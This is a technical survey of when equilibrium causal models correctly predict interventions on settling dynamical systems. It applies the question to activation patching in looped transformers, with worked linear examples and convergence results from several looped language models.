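| Intervention | Equation replaced | Pressure | Outflow | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Hold depth at 5 by accelerating the tub | Pressure law | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Hold depth at 5 with a hose | Filling rule | 5 | 10 | 5 |
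| Hold outflow at 8 with a hose | Filling rule | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The second and third rows both "set D to 5", but they are different experiments. In the second, someone accelerates the whole tub so that the effective gravity falls to 0.6 of its normal value. The water is deeper, but the pressure at the drain is the same as before. In the third, a hose adds or removes water to keep the depth at 5. The Markov ordering graph has no arrows out of depth, so its prediction for "set D" matches only the second row.

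The causal ordering graph has limits too. It directly represents interventions on a whole group of equations and variables, so it doesn't cover holding the depth constant with a hose, because the filling rule and depth belong to different groups. To predict that result, the modeller has to replace the filling rule and then rerun causal ordering, which gives the correct order, depth → pressure → outflow. The method also assumes that the equations have a unique solution before and after the intervention.

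Blom and colleagues conclude that calling the Markov ordering graph "the causal graph" is a misnomer. They argue that Dash combined two steps, taking the equations to equilibrium and drawing a graph of only the variables, and that only the second step fails to commute with interventions. Weinberger objects that denying such graphs a causal reading conflicts with the rest of the literature and needs further scrutiny.

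Dash's practical warning still applies to graphs learned from data. As Mooij and colleagues point out, a dynamic equation shows which variable it governs because that variable's rate of change is on the left-hand side. Setting the rate to zero removes this information unless the modeller records it separately. Measurements of settled tubs don't contain this information, and from such data Dash's discovery algorithm recovered the Markov ordering graph.

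A neural network's code supplies these labels for individual activations, but a researcher who summarizes the network with new, higher-level variables needs to record which part of the computation each equation came from.

### From differential equations to a structural model

Mooij and colleagues worked out when this procedure produces an ordinary structural causal model. They start with differential equations that give each variable's rate of change in terms of other variables and possibly its own value. They model a clamp as a controller that adds κ(ξ − X) to the rate of X, where ξ is the target value and κ is the controller's strength. As κ grows without limit, the controller overrides everything else that affects X, and the equilibrium equation for X becomes X = ξ.

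Their main assumption is stability. Without interventions, the system must have exactly one equilibrium and reach it from every starting state. The same must hold for every clamp the model is meant to cover, at every value of the clamp, except that the system only has to reach equilibrium from states where the clamped variables start at their set values.

Under these assumptions, the labelled equilibrium equations correctly predict where the system settles after each of those clamps. If each equation also has a unique solution for its own variable, the modeller can rewrite the equations as a structural causal model in which no variable appears in its own equation. The graph may still contain cycles.

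Self-regulation matters here because an equation can't be solved for a variable it doesn't contain, and the bathtub's settled filling rule doesn't contain depth.

A row of masses joined by springs, with friction, does meet the conditions. Suppose two masses sit between walls at positions 0 and 3, and all the springs are identical. Each mass settles halfway between its neighbours, so Q₁ = Q₂/2 and Q₂ = (Q₁ + 3)/2, and the masses come to rest at 1 and 2. If someone holds the first mass at 2, the second equation correctly puts the other at 2.5, even though the graph has arrows in both directions between the masses.

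Dash nevertheless lists a mass on a spring among the systems that can fail. Dash's version has a separate node for the spring force, so the mass's position affects its acceleration only through that force. Mooij and colleagues write the force directly in terms of the positions and treat each mass's position and momentum as one variable.

Their model of wolves and rabbits shows why being able to solve the equations isn't enough. The number of rabbits R changes at the rate R(a − bW), where W is the number of wolves and a and b are positive constants. If nobody intervenes, the two populations normally cycle forever.

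If W is held fixed at any value other than a/b, the only equilibrium is R = 0. This correctly predicts the outcome when W is above a/b, because there are enough wolves to wipe out the rabbits, but when W is below a/b, any rabbits present at the start multiply without limit. Mooij and colleagues describe the clamped system as stable for every value except a/b, but by their own equation it is unstable below a/b.

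Bongers, Blom and Mooij (2018), in *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, extended this approach to systems with random starting states and parameters, and to rules involving higher-order rates such as acceleration. They also dropped the requirement for a single equilibrium, which allows for cases such as a particle slowed by friction, whose stopping point depends on its starting position and speed. They proved that settling and intervening still commute under certain convergence assumptions, but the resulting structural model may have many solutions or none.

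This framework can include the bathtub because it lets a variable appear in its own equation, as depth does in D = D + 0.1(I − O). Clamping the depth replaces this equation and gives the right outflow. Clamping the outflow at 8 turns the depth equation into D = D − 0.2, which correctly has no solution because the depth never settles.

### Transient and lasting effects

Even a model that correctly predicts the new equilibrium can leave out how the system gets there. In *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) propose treating a change to a system's current state separately from a change to the rules it follows.

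One example is a simulated tumour that grows towards a maximum size. A treatment on day 10 removes 60% of its volume. The tumour then regrows as before, about ten days behind an untreated tumour, and approaches the same final size. Researchers who make the standard comparison between the two tumours will see a large effect soon after treatment and almost none much later, so their result depends on when they measure it.

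They therefore add a second definition, under which an intervention has no effect on the dynamics if the untreated system could have followed the same path from some other starting state or time. The day-10 treatment meets this definition. In a version of the model with two competing cell types, changing the maximum size of one population does not meet it, because the tumour then follows a path that the original rules don't allow.

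This definition distinguishes a one-step patch from a constant push in a process that repeats the same rule. After a one-step patch, the process follows its usual rule from a new state, whereas a constant push changes the rule. In the earlier example with a(t+1) = a(t)/2 + x, adding 4 at every step has the same effect as raising x by 4.

But changing the state and changing the rules don't correspond exactly to transient and lasting effects. Steele and colleagues note that a single change of state can move a system permanently to a different equilibrium if its rules allow more than one. They would still say the change had no effect on the dynamics.

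The bathtub is the opposite case. Doubling the drain size changes the dynamics, yet the outflow still returns to its old value. After the initial jump to 12, the outflow falls to 9.6 in one step, whereas with the original drain it would fall from 12 only to 10.8. An equilibrium summary would need to record a transient effect on outflow and a lasting effect on depth.

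## When does patching the summary match patching the unrolled computation?

If a process repeats a linear step, we can calculate exactly what a one-step patch, a clamp and a constant push each do, and compare the results with the summary's prediction. Real networks aren't linear, but the linear case shows most of the ways a summary can go wrong.

### The linear case

Suppose each step computes

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·x,

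where h is a list of numbers, x is an input that stays the same throughout the run, and A and B are matrices of fixed weights. Suppose also that every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in size. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a particular direction.) Multiplying any vector by A again and again then shrinks it towards zero.

A fixed point satisfies h* = A·h* + B·x, so

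h* = (I − A)^(−1)·B·x,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Subtracting the fixed-point equation from the step rule gives h(t+1) − h* = A·(h(t) − h*). Each step multiplies the gap between the state and the fixed point by A, so the process settles at h* from any starting state.

Suppose a *one-step patch* changes the state by δ at step s. Afterwards the patched and unpatched runs follow the same rule, so each step multiplies the difference between them by A. At step T the difference is

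A^(T−s)·δ,

which fades to zero. It can grow before it fades. In the first two-component example, raising a by 4 raised b by 8 one step later.

In a *constant push* of δ that begins at step s, each addition spreads and fades like a separate one-step patch, and the effects add up. At step T the difference is (I + A + A² + … + A^(T−s))·δ, which tends to

(I − A)^(−1)·δ.

For a *clamp*, split the state into the clamped part a and the rest, b, and split A into four blocks, so that A_ba is the effect of a on the next b, and so on. With a held at α, the rest follows

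b(t+1) = A_bb·b(t) + A_ba·α + B_b·x.

This is another linear process, with A_bb in place of A. If it settles, it settles at

b* = (I − A_bb)^(−1)·(A_ba·α + B_b·x).

The equilibrium summary consists of the same step equations, one for a and one for b, with the time labels removed. The intervention do(a = α) replaces the equation for a with a = α and leaves the equation for b unchanged. Solving the equation for b then gives the same b*. So the summary correctly predicts the effect of a clamp as long as the clamped process settles and each equation is still labelled with the variable it updates.

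A constant push on a can lead to the same state as a clamp. If the push eventually brings a to α, then b also ends up at b*, because b's equation is the same in both cases.

### Two units that feed each other

Consider two units that each read the other's last value:

a(t+1) = 0.5·b(t) + x and b(t+1) = 0.5·a(t).

When x = 3, a settles at 4 and b at 2, and when x = 6, a settles at 8 and b at 4. If the x = 6 run is the donor and the x = 3 run is the recipient, patching a means setting it to 8 in the x = 3 run.

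| Intervention on a | b at step s+1 | s+2 | s+3 | s+4 | s+5 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step patch to 8 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.125 | 2 |
| Clamp at 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Constant push of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.625 | 4.67 |
| Constant push of 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.875 | 3.875 | 3.97 | 4 |

Under do(a = 8), the summary gives b = 4. This is correct for the clamp and for the push of 3, which eventually raises a to 8. It is wrong for the push of 4, which raises a above 8 because b feeds part of the increase back to a.

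After the one-step patch, b has its normal value on every second step, because the disturbance passes back and forth between the two units. A researcher who read b two or four steps after the patch would find no effect.

Now clamp b at the donor's value of 4 instead. Unit a settles at 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5, a quarter of the way from its normal value to the donor's, because it still reads the recipient's input directly. The summary gives 5 as well, but only because its graph has arrows in both directions between a and b. In settled runs a is always 4x/3 and b is always 2x/3, and two simpler graphs without a loop fit those values just as well:

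| Graph | Equations | b when a is clamped at 8 | a when b is clamped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → a → b | a = 4x/3, b = a/2 | 4 | 4 |
| x → b → a | b = 2x/3, a = 2b | 2 | 8 |
| Loop between a and b | a = 0.5b + x, b = 0.5a | 4 | 5 |

The last row matches the real process. In the first graph, patching b has no effect on a, while in the second it moves a all the way to the donor's value. A researcher can't tell which graph is right from ordinary settled runs, because all three agree on every input.

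### A clamp that stops the process from settling

The formula for a clamp works only if the eigenvalues of A_bb are also below 1 in size, and a stable A doesn't guarantee this. Take a process with no input:

a(t+1) = −0.3·a(t) − 0.5·b(t)

b(t+1) = a(t) + 1.1·b(t)

Without feedback from a, b would grow by 10% per step. But when b rises, it pushes a down, and a lower a brings b back down. The eigenvalues of the full process are 0.4 ± 0.1i, with magnitude about 0.41, so it converges quickly to zero.

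Clamping a at 1 removes this correction. From then on b(t+1) = 1 + 1.1·b(t), so b goes from 0 to 1, 2.1 and 3.31, and reaches about 36 after 16 steps. Solving the summary equation b = 1 + 1.1b still gives an answer, b = −10, or −10α for a clamp at any value α. This is a fixed point of the clamped process, but b stays there only if it starts exactly there. Starting from zero, b moves away from it, and the summary's solution gives no sign of this.

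Adding −3.7 to a at every step makes the process settle at a = 1 and b = −10, which is the state the summary gives for a = 1 and which the clamp can't reach. The constant push works because a can still change in response to b.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the physical example of a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart. The cart's movements keep the pendulum up, so holding the cart in place makes the pendulum fall. Holding the pendulum's angle fixed doesn't cause this problem. Similarly, clamping b instead of a is safe in the example above, because a on its own shrinks at every step.

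Beretta shows that a stable linear process stays stable under every clamp if its variables can be ordered so that each depends only on itself and earlier ones. The same argument works for blocks of variables. In most language models, each token position depends only on itself and earlier positions. If such a model were linear and looped, clamping the whole state at one position could not destabilize it, because the eigenvalues of the remaining positions were already among those of the full process. Clamping only part of the state at a position could still destabilize it.

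### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define in general when a detailed causal model and a simpler one agree. The definition uses two translations. The function τ turns a state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, and the function ω does the same for interventions. The simpler model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

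τ(X) under do(i) has the same distribution as Y under do(ω(i)),

where X stands for the detailed variables and Y for the simpler model's variables. In other words, intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result must match simplifying the intervention and applying it to the simpler model. This resembles Dash's test of whether settling and intervening commute, except that the modeller chooses which interventions to permit.

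Every intervention on the simpler model must also correspond to at least one on the detailed model. And if one intervention does everything another does and more, their translations must be related in the same way. To see why, suppose the detailed model has two variables, X₁ and X₂, and the simpler one keeps only their sum. If X₁ is 1, setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second action adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the simpler one it would mean setting the sum to 0 after already fixing it at 1.

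An inexact transformation can make the effect of an intervention ambiguous, as happened in cholesterol research. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which current medical consensus regards as harmful, with HDL, which it regards as protective, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease. Researchers once treated the total as a cause of heart disease, and when they changed patients' diets to raise it, some experiments found more heart disease and others found less. Setting a node that stands for 16 iterations is ambiguous in the same way, because it can correspond to different interventions on those iterations.

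A summary that merges several activations into an average can have the same problem. Suppose one unit adds its own value to a later layer's total and another adds three times its value. Raising their average by 1 raises the total by 2 if only the first unit changes, and by 6 if only the second does. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with one layer of causes and one of effects, averaging each layer gives an exact transformation if every cause has the same total effect on the second layer.

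Their Theorem 12 covers processes that settle. It assumes that

- each step computes X(t+1) = A·X(t) + E, where E may be random but keeps the same value throughout a run;
- A is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor;
- each permitted intervention holds some of the variables at chosen values at every step.

Let τ give the state that X approaches in the long run. The theorem says that the following model is then an exact transformation of the process:

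Y_i = (Σ_{j≠i} A_ij·Y_j + F_i) / (1 − A_ii),

where F has the same distribution as E. In a looped network that receives its input again at every iteration, B·x has the role of E.

The proof depends on the fact that a contraction is still a contraction after clamping. A clamp makes any two states agree on the clamped variables, so it cannot move them farther apart. The clamped process therefore has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from every starting state.

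Being a contraction is a stronger requirement than having eigenvalues below 1. In the example where clamping a made b diverge, consider two states that differ by 1 in b alone. One step later they differ by 0.5 in a and 1.1 in b, a distance of about 1.21. The step moved them apart, so it isn't a contraction and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also leaves out some processes that settle under every clamp, such as the first two-component example, which isn't a contraction either.

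One-step patches aren't among the theorem's permitted interventions, but they can be translated correctly by leaving the summary unchanged. In the two-unit example, setting a to 8 for one step doesn't change where the process settles, so the summary should still predict b = 2. The error comes from translating both this patch and the clamp as do(a = 8). Some other patches have no translation. For example, overwriting a with 8 on every second step makes b alternate between 4 and 2 forever, so there is no settled value to predict.

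### Pushes and partial clamps

Beretta extends these results to linear processes that receive fresh random noise at every step, and studies two kinds of lasting intervention.

An *additive intervention* is a constant push. It can't destabilize the process, because it leaves A unchanged.

A *forcing intervention* pulls a variable towards a target with strength F, like the controller that Mooij and colleagues use to model a clamp. At each step, the variable's new value is a weighted average of the target, with weight F/(1+F), and the value the process would have computed. With F = 1, the new value is halfway between the two. In the two-unit example, pulling a towards 8 with F = 1 makes the units settle at about a = 6.3 and b = 3.1.

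Beretta proves that settling commutes with both kinds of intervention, provided the process is still stable after the intervention. A forcing intervention can make it unstable. In the pendulum model, a pull of strength 1 on the cart is already too strong. The example in which clamping a made b diverge stays stable under a stronger pull, and settles as long as the target has a weight below about 79%. So a partial patch may give a stable answer when the full patch doesn't.

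Because fresh noise keeps the state moving, Beretta's summary describes a scaled long-run average. A snapshot may not show the causal relationship at all. Suppose X is pure noise and Y(t) = 0.5·X(t−1) plus its own noise. X drives Y, but their values at the same step are statistically independent.

Randomness also makes it harder to infer the effect of a clamp from settled behaviour. In *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding*, Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2026) model an equilibrium as the outcome of a Gibbs sampler, a procedure that redraws one variable at a time given the current values of the others. To clamp a variable, they hold it fixed instead of redrawing it. The other variables in the same feedback group then settle into the distribution they have among ordinary settled samples in which the clamped variable happened to take that value. Researchers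 could therefore read the effect of a clamp on those variables directly from ordinary data, but this result relies on the Gibbs sampler. Teh and colleagues note that the effect of an intervention depends on the underlying process, and that other processes may have no equilibrium after an intervention.

The shortcut fails in the two-unit example. In ordinary settled runs, b = 4 always comes with a = 8, but clamping b at 4 when x = 3 gives a = 5.

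### Nonlinear steps

The contraction argument doesn't need linearity. Suppose a nonlinear step F satisfies

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ c·‖h − h′‖

for all states h and h′, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance and c is below 1. The process then has a single fixed point for each input, and so does every clamped version of it. Replacing the clamped variable's equation in the summary gives the right settled state. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their theorem extends to nonlinear steps, although the summary's equations may then have no explicit solution and a modeller has to solve them numerically.

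The factor c also limits how long a disturbance can last. After n steps, a one-step patch of size δ has an effect of at most cⁿ·δ. With c = 0.8, it takes 21 steps to guarantee that the effect has shrunk a hundredfold, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.0115 and 0.8²¹ is about 0.0092.

| Contraction factor c | Steps to shrink a disturbance a hundredfold | Share that can remain after 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.002% |
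| 0.8 | 21 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 44 | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 459 | 85% |

The same limit applies to a clamp. After n steps, the remaining distance to the new settled state is at most cⁿ times what it was when the clamp began. If a network with c = 0.9 runs for 16 iterations and a researcher clamps a value from iteration 12 onwards, up to 66% of the distance may be left after the remaining four or so steps. The summary would then give the correct settled state but not the output the researcher measures.

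Small updates can also make a process look closer to settling than it is. The distance to the fixed point can be as much as 1/(1 − c) times the size of the next update. With c = 0.99, a state about to move by 0.01 could still be 1 unit away.

Deep equilibrium models define their output as the fixed point of a repeated step. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) explains that the number of iterations such a network needs depends on the contraction rate and the difficulty of the input. A clamped network may therefore settle in time on an easy input but not on a hard one.

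Few steps are contractions over their whole range, but a smooth step is almost linear close to a fixed point. There, the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes that relate each output to each input, takes the place of A. If the eigenvalues of J are below 1 in size, a small push δ shifts the fixed point by a vector v, where v = δ + J·v, so v = (I − J)^(−1)·δ. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (2021) uses an equation of this form to find how an equilibrium moves when a parameter changes, and to design interventions. The formula holds only for small changes, and an activation patch can be large.

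*Transformer Field Theory* takes a similar first-order approach to ordinary transformers. In its experiments on models like GPT-2, effects stayed roughly proportional to the patch only within a limited range of patch sizes. For patches over several layers, its equation adds the original difference between donor and recipient at every depth. This is a push, although the paper describes it as replacing the activations. In the two-unit example, the original difference is 4, and adding it at every step takes a to 9.33 instead of 8. With a true replacement, the amount needed to hold a at 8 would fall from 4 to 3, because b's rise also pulls a upwards.

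### When the starting state matters

A process that is not a contraction may have several fixed points. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) notes that an equilibrium network's result can depend on the initial guess in the search for a fixed point.

A one-variable example is h(t+1) = tanh(2·h(t)), where tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The process settles near 0.96 if it starts above zero and near −0.96 if it starts below. Once it has settled at −0.96, it returns there after a one-step patch to −0.1, but a one-step patch to 0.1 leads to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and eventually 0.96, where it stays. The summary h = tanh(2h) has three solutions, including an unstable one at zero, and doesn't show which one the process will reach.

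A conserved quantity creates a whole range of possible equilibria. Suppose a network stores a number m and never changes it:

m(t+1) = m(t) and b(t+1) = 0.5·b(t) + m(t).

In the settled state, b = 2m, but the equation for m reduces to m = m, which doesn't determine its value. If m starts at 1, a one-step patch to 3 moves b from 2 to 6 permanently. The patch has the same effect as a clamp because the process never undoes it.

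Residual updates make this easy. If a block reads part of the residual stream but never writes to it, that part stays unchanged. Looped models that receive their input only as a starting state need something like this to settle without losing the input.

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, study a chemical example. An enzyme E binds to a substrate S to form a complex C, which then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate and the product flows out. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes unless someone intervenes on E or C. With the reaction rates from their simulations, their formulas give these settled values:

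| Intervention | 1 unit of enzyme at the start | 2 units of enzyme at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | S = 0.80, C = 0.36 | S = 0.31, C = 0.36 |
| Hold S at 1 | C = 0.42 | C = 0.83 |
| Hold E at 1 | S = 0.51, C = 0.36 | S = 0.51, C = 0.36 |

Without an intervention, the amount of complex doesn't depend on the initial amount of enzyme. Holding the substrate fixed makes the amount of complex depend on the initial enzyme. Holding the free enzyme fixed makes the amount of substrate stop depending on the initial enzyme. If the complex is held at any level other than 0.36, the system never settles.

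Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model with these four substances as its variables can represent all of this. To correctly predict the effect of clamping any three substances, the model must use a particular equation for the fourth. The four resulting equations don't contain the starting amounts, so when nobody intervenes they have many solutions, and nothing in the model determines which one is right.

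Their alternative is a *causal constraints model*, which pairs each equation with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. In the enzyme model, free and bound enzyme add up to their starting total unless someone intervenes on either of them. A structural causal model is a special case in which each equation holds unless someone intervenes on the variable it determines.

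They prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system of differential equations that has a unique solution under every clamp. The model can also have no solution when a system doesn't settle. In the earlier example of wolves and rabbits, it correctly has no equilibrium when someone holds the number of wolves too low.

But the modeller has to know much more. The construction in the proof uses a separate constraint for every possible set of clamped variables, and each constraint contains the settled state that the full dynamics produce. A more compact model requires finding the conserved quantities. If researchers will never intervene on certain variables, an ordinary structural causal model may be enough. For the enzyme system, it is enough as long as nobody intervenes on the complex.

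### Conditions for agreement

These theorems concern dynamical systems in general, and no published work applying them to activation patching has come to light. The conditions below are therefore a derivation from the theorems and the examples above, not an established result about neural networks. Together they are enough for do(a = α) in an equilibrium summary to give the output of a looped network in which someone clamps a at α:

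1. The network applies the same step, with the same weights and the same input, at every iteration.
2. The summary keeps the step's equations, labelled with the variables they update, and the do-operation replaces only the equation for a.
3. The experimenter holds a at α at every iteration from some point until the output. For a one-step patch in a process with a single fixed point that attracts every state, the right prediction is no lasting change. For a constant push, the modeller has to add the pushed amount to a's step equation instead of replacing it.
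4. The rest of the network settles while a is held. In a linear network, this requires the eigenvalues of A_bb to be below 1 in size. In a nonlinear one, it is enough for the step to be a contraction.
5. The clamped network settles at the same state from every starting state that can occur. If it doesn't, the summary also has to include whatever determines the outcome, such as a conserved quantity.
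6. Enough iterations remain after the clamp begins. With a contraction factor of c, n iterations leave at most cⁿ of the initial distance to the new settled state.
7. If a combines several activations, every way of setting them that gives a the value α has the same effect on the rest of the network.

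## Do trained looped networks reach an equilibrium?

An equilibrium description applies only if the network settles. Some trained looped transformers settle on almost every token, while others keep drifting. Whether a network settles depends largely on how it was trained and whether it receives its input again at every iteration.

### The parts of a looped network

Huginn has opening and closing layers around its shared block, but some looped transformers have only the block. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, concentrated on four models:

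| Model | Opening, shared and closing layers | Receives the input again at every iteration | Typical iterations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | Yes | 32 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | Yes | 32 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | Yes | 8 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | No | 4 |

Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary language model that researchers converted into a looped one. Ouro's loop starts from the embedded text and never receives it again. The other three start from random noise and get the text from the opening layers at every iteration.

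All four networks run the whole block before returning to its first layer. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a language model with 20 billion parameters that instead runs each layer twice before starting the next, which gives the layer little chance to reach an equilibrium.

Deep equilibrium models define their output as a fixed point and use a numerical solver to find it. The steps depend on the solver, and another solver could reach the same fixed point through different steps. Overwriting a value during the search only changes the solver's current guess. To change what the network computes, a researcher has to change the fixed-point equation, as a do-operation on an equilibrium summary does.

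In a looped transformer, the steps are the computation itself, and they are not guaranteed to reach a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes an intermediate design, the Attractor Model, which refines an ordinary network's output until another step would barely change it.

### Each layer settles at its own point

Blayney and colleagues ran their models for 128 iterations on 256 maths word problems. They treated each layer's state at the 128th iteration as an approximate fixed point, and measured how far the layer's state was from it at each earlier iteration. This distance is zero at the last iteration by definition, so the evidence for an equilibrium is how early it drops. It dropped quickly in Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's states kept drifting.

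Ouro's individual steps also became small, even though it never reached a fixed point, so step size alone is weak evidence of settling.

In the models that settled, different layers often approached different states, and the residual stream then follows the same closed path on every iteration. This is still an equilibrium. If a block has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and a fixed point h, then h = B₂(B₁(h)). Applying B₁ to both sides gives B₁(h) = B₁(B₂(B₁(h))), so the state after the first layer is also a fixed point, of the loop that starts one layer later.

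Huginn's equilibrium description is a cycle of four layer states, h₁ → h₂ → h₃ → h₄ → h₁, with the input entering at h₁. A single node with an arrow to itself would describe only the state at the end of the block.

A small example shows how the single node can mislead. Let u be the state after the first layer and v the state after the second, with

u = v/2 + x and v = u + 2.

When x = 1, u settles at 4 and v settles at 6. If a researcher takes 6 to be "the settled state" and replaces the value after the first layer with 6, v becomes 8, even though the researcher meant to change nothing.

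The ring also shows that some clamps can't stop the network from settling. Holding the entire state fixed after one layer, at every token, cuts the ring and leaves the other layers as an ordinary chain, which settles within one iteration. In the example, holding u at 8 immediately gives v = 10. But most patches replace only part of the state or only some tokens, so the rest of the network still loops and may not settle.

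Attention, which moves information between tokens, settles along with the states. Blayney and colleagues proved that a layer's attention pattern can change only slightly between iterations if its input changes only slightly. It is therefore reasonable to draw fixed arrows between tokens for an ordinary run, but a large patch could redirect attention and change those arrows.

On the full set of test problems, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did something other than approach a fixed point, such as circling indefinitely. With a long system prompt describing the model's personality, this rose to 0.14%, and about 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token. Even exceptions this rare could therefore affect a patching experiment that averages over many prompts.

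### Why the input has to come back

Ouro's fixed-point equation is h = F(h), which doesn't contain the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that for almost all weights, a network like this has only isolated fixed points, so the input can affect the settled state only by determining which one the loop reaches. This dependence on the input is also hard to learn, because near a stable fixed point, the effect of a small input change shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations.

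The earlier example in which a network stores a number m by never changing it is an exception, but only if the multiplier is exactly 1. With a multiplier of 0.99, m keeps 96% of its value after four iterations but only 28% after 128. A network that stops after four iterations can therefore retain its input without settling.

If the network receives the input at every iteration, its fixed point can vary smoothly with the input. Labovich shows that near a stable fixed point, a small change Δx in the input moves the settled state by approximately

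(I − J)^(−1)·K·Δx,

where J contains the slopes of one iteration with respect to the state and K the slopes with respect to the input. This is the earlier formula for a constant push, with K·Δx as the push.

Labovich tested these ideas by training small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums, a running-total task on strings of bits. After training on 32-bit strings, every configuration without the repeated input scored 0% on 512-bit strings.

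Repeating the input wasn't always enough to make the loop converge. One sudoku design repeated the input but didn't normalize the state at the end of each iteration, and it never converged. In the sudoku models that did normalize the state, all eigenvalues of J had magnitude below 1 at every state the loop converged to. This is direct evidence of local stability, but only for small models without clamping.

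Blayney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with untrained 12-layer networks, where removing the repeated input made every version unstable. But networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps were unstable even with the repeated input, so the lack of repeated input may not be the only reason Ouro drifts.

They also controlled stability directly by training small versions of Parcae in which each iteration multiplied the carried-over state by a fixed number. Training used at most 16 iterations. With a multiplier of 0.25, the model's layers kept behaving consistently up to 128 iterations. With a multiplier of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 iterations.

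### Tokens settle at different times

A network can be close to equilibrium on average while some of its tokens are still changing. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a small looped language model with a random number of iterations, averaging about eight. At each iteration, Logan measured how much the model's predicted probabilities for the next token had changed since the previous iteration, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

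| Iteration | Average divergence from the previous iteration | Tokens still changing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | Nearly all |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 10% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

Logan counted a token as still changing if its divergence was above 0.001. Half of the tokens had settled by about iteration 6, but a third were still changing at iteration 7. Whitespace settled earliest and content words latest. The results come from one training run of one small model.

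These figures also give a rough estimate of how quickly a late clamp would take effect. The average divergence fell by a factor of about 64 between iterations 8 and 16. For small changes, divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so the changes shrank by about 23% per iteration. If a clamped network settled at the same rate, which Logan didn't test, a clamp applied with four iterations left would reach only about two thirds of its full effect by the last iteration.

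Huginn's tokens also settle at different times. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% at every further iteration. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position was a poor predictor of when it would settle. An equilibrium summary may therefore fit some tokens in a sentence but not others.

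*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, counting a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By this test, 98–100% of tokens settled in the three models that receive the input again, including Huginn. In Ouro-2.6B, 93–96% settled, but in Ouro-1.4B only 10–19% did.

But the test is lenient. If each step were 0.7 times the size of the one before, the fifth step would be less than a quarter the size of the first, but about 17% of the total distance would remain. The result for Ouro-2.6B therefore doesn't show that the model reaches a fixed point.

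The most likely next token can also settle long before the state does. In six of the eight models, the top prediction was already final after one iteration for 76–89% of the generated tokens, but Huginn took 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90%. A researcher who scores a patch only by the top prediction could miss changes still under way in the state.

Olszowiec and colleagues also tested whether the starting state matters. Adding noise 50 times the size of the starting state had little effect on the models that receive the input again. This is evidence that these models meet the condition of reaching the same state from different starting points, although the test covered only unclamped runs.

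### Holding earlier tokens at their settled values

A common way to save memory indirectly tests clamping. As a language model generates text, it stores keys and values, which are vectors that later tokens read from earlier ones. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each iteration. If it stores only the last set, each new token reads the earlier tokens' final keys and values at every iteration of its own loop, which in effect clamps what it reads from them.

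Huang and colleagues prove that if the earlier tokens' values converge and the new token's update is a contraction, the new token settles at the same state whether the model stores those values from every iteration or only from the last. Their experiments show that this depends on training. They trained one model with always exactly five iterations and computed the training signal through all five. Storing only the last iteration's values raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21%. When they computed the training signal through only the last two iterations, the increase was at most 3%.

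Huginn passes this test too. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that Huginn loses no accuracy on maths problems when it shares one set of keys and values across iterations. The evidence on Ouro is mixed. The same paper found that Ouro lost about 6 percentage points with one way of sharing and failed completely with another. But according to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Ouro's developers found that keeping only the last set barely reduced accuracy, while keeping only the first cut it from 78.9% to 18.7%.

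Success on this test is encouraging but limited. The clamp uses values that the network reaches by itself, not values from a donor run.

### Stopping at convergence

A designer can let a network run until it settles instead of fixing the number of iterations. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes FPRM, a puzzle-solving model with 7 million parameters that stops when another iteration would change its state by less than a set fraction. FPRM solved 94.2% of a set of very hard sudokus and used more iterations on harder puzzles. A rule like this could also give a clamped network the extra iterations it needs to settle.

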